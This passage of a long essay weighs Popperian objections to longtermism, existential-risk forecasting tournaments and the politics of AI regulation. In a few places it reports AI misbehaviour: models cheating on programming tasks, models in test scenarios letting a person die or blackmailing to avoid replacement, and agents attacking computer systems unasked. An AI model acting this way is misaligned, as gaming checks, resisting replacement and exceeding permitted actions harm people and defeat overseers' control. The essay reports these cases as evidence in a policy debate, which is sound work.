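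The physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Calculating the date of an eclipse is prediction. His example of prophecy is the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation had only an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Deutsch objects that the outcome depends on knowledge people have yet to create, so nobody can list the possibilities, let alone give the odds.

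Deutsch also thinks prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because people can imagine future problems more easily than solutions nobody has invented. When he was a student, some people feared the world would run out of europium, a rare element that produced the red in colour televisions. Later screens worked differently and did not need europium phosphors in a picture tube.

His central claim is that problems are inevitable but solvable. If the laws of physics do not forbid something, the only obstacle to achieving it is a lack of knowledge about how to do it. He concludes that all evils come from insufficient knowledge.

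Deutsch's case against the precautionary principle follows from this. People already live among dangers they have not noticed, so he rejects the principle's assumption that the present is safe and new things are dangerous. The only way to prepare for a threat nobody foresees is to build up the knowledge and wealth that will help people respond when it appears.

The history of HIV illustrates this. Doctors first recognised AIDS in 1981. By then, biologists studying tumour viruses in animals had discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme HIV uses to copy itself, and a chemist had made the drug AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. AZT turned out to block the enzyme, and in 1987 it became the first approved treatment for HIV. If a government had restricted research on animal tumour viruses in the 1960s, it could not have known that it was delaying the response to a human epidemic.

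The argument is strongest against broad rules that restrict anything not proved safe, and weaker against a limit on one technology, since people can keep learning in other fields. It also depends on useful knowledge arriving in time. Physicists learned to build nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to stop a missile, and there is still no reliable defence against a large attack. Deutsch expects open societies, because they tolerate criticism, to create knowledge faster than their enemies, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

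Deutsch's own standard for explanations allows for precautions against particular dangers. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. The tilt of the Earth's axis meets this standard as an explanation of the seasons, because it also implies that Australia has summer while Europe has winter. A myth about a sad goddess could be changed to fit any pattern of seasons. An argument that AI will be dangerous simply because it will be powerful is also easy to vary. An argument that a particular training method rewards deception, supported by experiments, is much harder to vary and could justify restricting that method.

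### Averaging over every possible future

Masrani and Chugg used Popper's ideas to make three objections to strong longtermism. The most technical is that nobody can calculate an expected value for the future, because the number of possible futures is infinite. For every whole number, for example, there is a possible future in which somebody shouts it.

Masrani explains why this matters with an example adapted from Deutsch. In an endless row of balls that alternate between white and black, half seem to be black. If someone rearranges the same balls so that two black ones follow each white one, two-thirds seem to be black, though neither colour ever runs out. If the black balls are futures in which humanity dies out, the probability of extinction depends on how someone happens to order them.

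The example proves that nobody can find a probability by counting an infinite list, but one can still assign probabilities to the futures on it. For example, the first could have a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1. When others raised this point, Masrani explained that he meant instead that without data, nobody has a good reason to choose one set of probabilities over another.

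Elliott Thornley replied with the example of a die. While it is in the air, someone might shout any number, so a roll can also happen in infinitely many ways. Yet the chance of a one is still 1/6, and anyone offered the same prize would rather bet on a one with a six-sided die than with a twenty-sided die. We can assign such probabilities by grouping the possibilities into a few outcomes that matter. For the future, Thornley suggests grouping them by whether humanity dies out before 2100.

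Grouping outcomes addresses the objection that the probability is undefined, but it does not tell us what the probability is. People can estimate the odds for a die because they know it has six similar faces and have watched many dice land, but they have no comparable record of civilisations reaching 2100.

The expected value is harder to defend than the probability because it also requires an average value for all the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose those futures have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each adds 1 to the sum, which grows without limit. Thornley avoids this problem by looking only for a minimum value. His method works if these futures are worth at least a certain amount on average, which someone who fears permanent tyranny or widespread suffering might deny.

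Cotton-Barratt thinks Masrani's objection is too weak to support his distrust of long-range forecasts, yet so broad that it seems to rule out ordinary estimates. If physicists established that the universe was finite and would end on a known date, the mathematical problem would disappear, but Masrani would presumably still distrust forecasts about the year one million. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani quotes Daniel's complaint that, under Masrani's reasoning, nobody could even give probabilities for the number of guests at tomorrow's Christmas party.

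### Invented and measured probabilities

Masrani's second objection is that longtermists treat invented numbers like measured ones. In the draft he criticises, an imaginary donor called Shivani can save about three lives by giving $10,000 to a malaria charity. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated the cost of saving a life from field data. By the draft's illustrative figures, the same gift to AI safety would save the equivalent of 100,000 lives, but nobody has measured how much such gifts reduce the risk from AI. Masrani regards the malaria figure as knowledge but thinks the AI safety figure represents ignorance.

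GiveWell's estimates also involve judgement, and Chugg grants that the difference is one of degree, but he argues that scepticism should increase with the amount of guesswork. A commenter on his essay proposed testing forecasters on events with a one-in-ten chance, since those who are inaccurate about these deserve little trust when they claim to recognise a one-in-ten-billion chance. The commenter added that checking forecasts against results becomes almost meaningless somewhere between one-in-a-thousand odds and much smaller ones.

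The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still have to act on one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. A government that rejects the rule on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 1%.

However, the decision reveals only whether the government is above or below 1%. It does not require a precise figure, and giving a range may be more honest.

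| Range of reasonable estimates | What the comparison of costs supports |
|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | Adopting the rule |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | Rejecting the rule |
| 0.1% to 10% | Neither, without a further reason |

In the last case, a Popperian might choose a cheaper rule that is easy to repeal and will produce better evidence.

Thornley makes the stronger claim that people must assign probabilities or risk accepting bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, is certain to lose 20 cents. Another participant replied that the argument applies only to people who are willing to bet, and that people can decline to. A private individual often can decline, but a regulator deciding whether to license a technology cannot, because refusing to decide also has consequences.

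Freitas-Groff, in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]*, argues that rules for making choices without exact probabilities have problems too. One such rule is to judge each option by the least favourable probabilities one considers reasonable. Suppose an urn contains red and yellow balls in unknown proportions, and anyone who correctly names the colour of the next ball drawn wins a prize. Choosing a colour by tossing a fair coin gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the proportions. But if the toss comes up red, someone who follows the rule will focus on the possibility that few balls are red. They may therefore pay to avoid seeing how the coin landed, which seems unreasonable. Freitas-Groff adds that the rule wouldn't necessarily defeat longtermism, and might instead produce a more pessimistic version focused on preventing the worst futures.

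### Can evidence count against strong longtermism?

Chugg's third objection, which Masrani shares, is that no evidence could refute the doctrine, because supporters of a project that looks ineffective can always assume a larger future. Suppose that spending $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With 100 trillion future people, the project saves an expected 100 lives, while the same money spent on malaria nets, at $4,000 per life, would save 250,000. With Greaves and MacAskill's main population estimate, which is ten billion times larger, the same project saves an expected trillion lives.

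Part of this objection rests on the wrong kind of test. Strong longtermism combines a moral judgement with factual claims. No experiment can refute a moral judgement, including Popper's view that duties to the present come first, but the factual claims are open to criticism. Greaves and MacAskill themselves found that malaria nets did 25 times as much good as AI safety under one set of inputs, and they accept that strong longtermism may have been false in earlier periods.

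In practice, advocates can still choose the inputs after they know which answer they want. A reader can guard against this by asking for the population estimate and the expected reduction in risk before seeing the result, and by checking whether the proposal would still be worthwhile if only people alive today counted.

### When unpredictability defeats longtermism

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts the use of probabilities and asks how quickly our influence on the future would have to fade for longtermism to fail. He compares spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on pandemic-risk research, which might slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

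Tarsney deliberately makes the second option look weak. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so spending it would raise the chance by two in 100 trillion.

Even if the research makes the difference, something may later cancel it. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Alternatively, a new intelligent species might have evolved and taken humanity's place anyway. Tarsney calls the yearly rate of such events r. If humanity stays on Earth, the benefit is roughly

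healthy years gained = p × v / r

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and v is the number of healthy years that civilisation provides each year, which he sets at six billion. When r is 1 in 10,000, the benefit lasts 10,000 years on average and comes to only 1.2 healthy years.

Settling other stars would change the result greatly. A civilisation that spreads in all directions occupies a volume that grows with the cube of time, so a longer-lasting benefit also reaches many more people. Over part of the range, cutting r to a tenth multiplies the benefit by 10,000. Tarsney assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people.

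| Yearly rate of cancelling events (r) | Healthy years gained if humanity stays on Earth | Healthy years gained if it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in a million | 120 | 470 billion |

The health programmes provide 10,000 healthy years in every case. Research therefore does better if r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year with space settlement, or below about 1 in 83 million a year without it. Most estimates of present extinction risk that Tarsney cites are at least 1 in 10,000 a year. On his cautious inputs, then, longtermism fails because of unpredictability if humanity stays on Earth, unless civilisation becomes extraordinarily secure.

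More generous inputs reverse this result. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and Earth eventually supported 100 times as much well-being as today, research would be the better choice even if a cancelling event happened about every 170 years.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r will be as low as one in a million. The research is worth about 474,000 healthy years, or 47 times as much as the health programmes. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance. Many people distrust expected-value reasoning when tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide the outcome. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

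The probabilities of those scenarios are disputed. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the most ambitious kinds of space settlement might have a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits he cannot prove that it is. No evidence available today could settle their disagreement, which supports Masrani's complaint about invented numbers.

Tarsney also assumes that the research helps on balance. It might backfire, for example by creating new dangers or a false sense of security. Suppose it had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, so that its net effect was a fiftieth as large. With space settlement, the threshold for r would fall only from 1 in 7,400 to about 1 in 20,000. Uncertainty about the direction of an effect therefore doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, but there must be grounds for thinking that help is more likely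 than harm. Popper's followers doubt that anyone can have such grounds about the distant future.

The model also implies that longtermist projects to change laws or policies are the most vulnerable, because later governments can repeal a law or abandon a treaty, and a reform may happen eventually without anyone's help. Extinction is much harder to undo. A few years' pause in AI development is therefore unlikely to affect the distant future unless it prevents a permanent catastrophe.

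### Optimistic forecasts have the same weakness

Popper's argument applies to hopeful forecasts as much as to gloomy ones. If nobody can predict future discoveries, nobody can know that people will discover how to control a superintelligent AI in time. Verdon's "zero or near zero" chance of catastrophe needs as much support as an estimate of 90%. So does Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will cause deaths, because it depends on future systems finding cures that nobody has yet imagined.

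Deutsch partly avoids this problem. He presents optimism as an explanation of why people have failed, not as a promise that they will succeed. A soluble problem may still go unsolved, and he accepts that civilisations have collapsed because they did not learn enough in time. Accelerationists who quote him to show that AI will turn out well are making a prophecy of the kind he rejects. His doubt that AI like today's can create new explanations is also partly a claim about future knowledge, though it can be tested against AI's record.

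Popper's warning about sacrificing one generation for another also applies to accelerationists who would accept a serious risk to everyone alive for the sake of a distant ideal, a civilisation spread across the stars.

A consistent fallibilist would therefore set aside both the trillions of future lives and the undiscovered cures, and ask which policy makes mistakes easier to correct. Often it is the one that lets people try things, because they learn little about a technology nobody uses. But, as with market competition, this works only if someone survives the mistakes. A government can lift a two-year pause that proves unnecessary, although some patients will have died waiting. A worldwide ban with no end date is harder to defend on these grounds, because it could stop people from gathering the evidence that it was a mistake.

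### Dangers that need no distant forecast

Chugg wants people to keep reducing the threat of nuclear war and pandemics. These dangers already exist, he writes, and acting on them requires no assumption about how many people will live in the future. Another critic, whose essay is also called *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, considers work on existential risk important too.

In 2020 one of Masrani's defenders argued that AI was different because nobody had built a human-level AI or one that set its own goals, so safety researchers had little to study. Daniel replied that nobody had observed six degrees of global warming either, and that AI systems had already shown smaller versions of the feared problems, such as pursuing badly specified goals. His reply is stronger now that OpenAI's agents have attacked computer systems without being asked to. Popper's advice to deal with concrete evils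 supports rules against that kind of behaviour, including rules that slow the release of similar agents until developers can prevent it.

Any forecast that superintelligence will cause extinction still depends on how people will build and control systems that do not yet exist. A forecast for the next five years normally involves far fewer unknown discoveries than one for the next thousand. But if AI speeds up research as much as both accelerationists and their opponents expect, five years may bring as many surprises as several decades once did. Estimates of AI risk, whether high or low, would then go out of date quickly, and rules based on them would need early review.

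## Checking how past forecasts of AI have fared

Readers can now compare some forecasts about AI with what happened. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other fields, and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions on matters such as foreign elections and the price of gold.

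### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They revised them in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. They explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

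Because a correct prediction of human extinction could never be rewarded, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts for dates after 2030, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters did better only because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that they are right about AI.

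The table gives the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| Cause | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

The groups agreed about natural disasters, for which scientists have a long record of past events, but their forecasts about AI, which has no such record, differed about eightfold.

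The AI figure for specialists comes from only 29 people, and the specialists as a group may not have been typical of their fields. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers noted that 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half the specialists dropped out. Estimates can also depend on how a question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities.

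### Why discussion did not close the gap

Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of argument, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

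Some participants blamed the format. They had argued through written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive format, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls.

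The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the danger. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates.

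Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which is still a twentieth of the worried group's final figure. On average, the researchers expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

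Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Someone who accepts the sceptics' dates still has good reason to support safety research, but much less reason to support an urgent halt.

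### What the forecasters got wrong by 2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
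|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, but both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. Specialists had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate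 about climate technology. These results don't show that specialists are generally better at forecasting new technology, or that forecasters always underestimate change.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

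### Why three good years say little about 2100

The institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. One reason is that both groups expected humanity to survive the 2020s. The specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, and the superforecasters at 0.0001%. If a reader starts out trusting the two groups equally, humanity's survival to 2030 should by itself raise the reader's confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.005%.

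Predicting what AI will be able to do is also different from predicting its effects. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, cheap AI able to replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' mistakes about mathematics tests are therefore a good reason for them to worry more. But even if they became certain of rapid progress, their estimate would still be only a sixth of the specialists', because the groups disagree about whether advanced AI would aim to kill everyone, whether it could, and how well people would respond.

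The next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, but warns that they may be wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such forecasts of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government must be able to justify limits on people's freedom, and that nobody can justify these numbers.

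An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low risk, but only from present systems, as titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Forecasters also have no reliable theory to use instead. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often one happens from thousands of smaller impacts and the physics of collisions. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable model for AI. They also note that the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates in the tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

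A forecaster might ask to be trusted because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ordinary records cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million questions to show that this forecaster was worse.

The number is so large because their example includes events of every probability, so the flaw affects only one question in a hundred. A test of only rare events would expose the flaw sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecaster were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. However, skill at judging dam failures or plane crashes might not carry over to superintelligence,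 so the lack of similar past cases remains the stronger objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer and clearer milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs. For extinction, they instead want policies that would be useful whether the risk is large or negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer critics by saying that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

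A government may also need less precise forecasts than the argument implies. Under the middle estimate of the harm from delay, a one-year slowdown saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 5,300. That reduction is about a twentieth of the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and less than a hundredth of the specialists' estimate. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. When the institute asked superforecasters and specialists how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

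In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that such estimates have little empirical evidence behind them. He thinks expert judgement may still be the best evidence available, and recommends that analysts also use methods that do not require a single probability.

### Which warnings people have been able to test

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), object to the theory behind the highest estimates. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions about present AI that could prove them wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence of its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. The Mechanize founders reply that the same reasoning could be used to treat a colleague's homemade biscuits as part of a plot to poison the office. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee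 how easily developers would get models with today's language ability to behave well.

They also reject the claim that developers will have only one chance to make superintelligence safe. They expect a long middle stage in which AI, like a company such as Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Developers could find and correct faults during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

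However, some older warnings did apply to weaker systems. Safety researchers had predicted that AI would exploit flaws in how people score its work and would resist being replaced. By 2025 testers had observed both behaviors. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and in invented scenarios, models from several companies let a person die to avoid being replaced. These scenarios showed that models could behave this way under pressure, but did not measure how often they would in ordinary use.

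Barnett and colleagues knew of the 2025 findings and thought they counted against Yudkowsky and Soares. They wrote that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human failings, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts alien motives. But an AI that threatens people to avoid being replaced fits both accounts, so "human drives" can also explain almost anything after the fact. Even human motives would not be very reassuring in a system much more powerful than any dictator.

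The attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 support the worried side by showing that misbehaviour is not confined to artificial tests. They also support its critics by showing that serious faults can come to light before anyone dies. Neither side has yet been able to test its prediction about a system that its makers could no longer stop. The worried side's record on timing is mixed, since developers have gone far beyond GPT-4, the limit proposed in the 2023 letter, without the catastrophe its signatories feared.

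### How the sceptics' predictions have done

Sceptics about AI's abilities have also made testable claims. David Deutsch thinks that science begins when someone notices a problem and guesses at an explanation, and that extracting patterns from data cannot replace this. Some who share his view say that language models only rearrange what people have already written.

That stronger claim has failed, because AI systems have now proved many open conjectures, and a proof of an open conjecture cannot be a copy of an earlier one. In 2026 OpenAI also announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, though many mathematicians criticised the announcement.

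The sociologist of science Harry Collins defends a narrower position in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, such as mathematics, chess and protein folding, where the rules are fixed or people have already cleaned the data. In the 1980s a program called BACON seemed to rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had given it data that already fitted the laws. Collins thinks that only members of a scientific community can decide what counts as data and find words for something unforeseen.

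Mathematical proofs do not refute this, and neither does the AI "co-scientist" that correctly suggested how DNA spreads between bacteria, because it still relied on people to do the experiments. But if Collins responded to every new success by calling another field closed, his position would become as hard to test as the one Barnett and colleagues criticise. He could avoid this by naming in advance a discovery that would change his mind.

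David Deutsch agreed with Sam Altman that a future model would show general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. This test is clear but very demanding. No human has passed it, and a model could fail it for decades while still transforming most of science.

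Failing the test would not make a model safe either. Software is close to what Collins calls a closed domain, because it has fixed rules and gives quick feedback. OpenAI's agents attacked other people's computers without needing a new theory of physics.

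## Working out what a pause or a rule would do in practice

Even with an accurate forecast of AI risk, a government would not know how companies and other countries would respond to a rule. Critics of caution expect large firms to use rules against smaller competitors. They also think a pause could drive dangerous work to worse places or become permanent. The best evidence about competition comes from other industries, but there are examples of pauses within AI, as OpenAI twice paused part of its own training in 2026.

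### Who profits from a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulators usually end up serving the companies they supervise. This regulatory capture happens because a few firms have much to gain from a rule while each customer loses very little. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 a year and splits the money equally among three firms. Each firm could profitably spend almost $100 million a year defending the rule, but no customer would spend more than $1 a year fighting it.

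Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added in 1983 that capture works best when those who profit from a rule have sincere allies. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained a day without legal competition. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI. His Baptists believe that AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are company heads who want rules that keep out start-ups and free, openly available models. He expects the bootleggers to win. He thinks the big American banks won in this way after the 2008 financial crisis, when they kept growing despite a law Congress passed to restrain them. The banks are a weak example, because they had been growing for decades and had bought several failing rivals during the crisis.

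The details of a rule are often better evidence of capture than the list of its supporters. In 1977 the United States in effect required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let many plants switch to cleaner coal from western states at lower cost. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, but the scrubber requirement also protected eastern mines that sold high-sulphur coal.

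### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg compared which outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began. A week afterwards, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%.

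Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the squares. Suppose three suppliers have 50, 30 and 20 clients. Their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the index is 0.38. If the smallest supplier loses half its clients, the index rises by 14% to 0.43, even though the largest has not gained any. In the GDPR study, much of the rise came from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook.

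By the end of 2018 the changes had disappeared overall but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The law therefore gave the largest companies an advantage, but the advantage did not last in most of the market.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found larger losses in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Most apps have few users, so the missing new apps probably mattered more than the departures. Because nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, halving their number also removes some future successes. The researchers estimate that in the long run the law reduces the benefit users get from apps by about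 a third, not counting any gain in privacy. The law covered most of the market at once, so they had no good unaffected group for comparison, and other changes in the store may explain part of the decline.

The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, and much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half for one that earns $10 million. An AI law with similar costs would probably also take a larger share of small firms' revenue unless it exempted them.

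### Which companies backed which AI laws

California's legislators tried to avoid this problem with size thresholds. Their 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm, but only for models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm all opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after obtaining changes, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

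In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch's *California Governor Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill SB 53* (2025).

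If these bills had mainly protected incumbents, the largest companies should have supported them, but most opposed them. Anthropic is the exception, but its support is little evidence either way, because SB 53 required it to publish plans like those it was already publishing. A licence to develop AI would fit Andreessen's theory better, because companies that already had licences and legal departments would have an advantage over newcomers. Sam Altman proposed licences for powerful models at a Senate hearing in May 2023.

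Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only an eighth as many in two years, well below California's limit. Regulators can lower the limit, but doing so will extend the rules to smaller companies and make the objection about incumbents more plausible.

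On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential proposal for a federal bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The bill would not have created the closed market that Andreessen describes. The critics' complaints better fit another form of regulatory capture, in which companies keep the regulator weak.

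Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, wants one national set of AI rules in place of separate state laws. Its main backers are Andreessen's firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Both sides have what Yandle called bootleggers, so commercial motives alone do not show which policy is better.

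### Does slowing down favour the leaders?

The investor Michael Burry suspects that a slowdown would mainly serve the leading companies. According to 母, the reasons he gave in September 2026 were that competitors were closing in fast, that calling one's own product dangerously powerful is good advertising before a share sale, and that companies could use talk of safety to hide disappointing growth.

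The facts support parts of this argument better than others. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which does not fit well with the idea of exploiting publicity. Anthropic still might, and Axios reported a view that slower progress could improve its finances by reducing its spending on computing. But in the previous 11 months Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of computing deals, which would be a burden if a slowdown left the machines idle. Burry also has a financial interest, since he disclosed bets against the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025.

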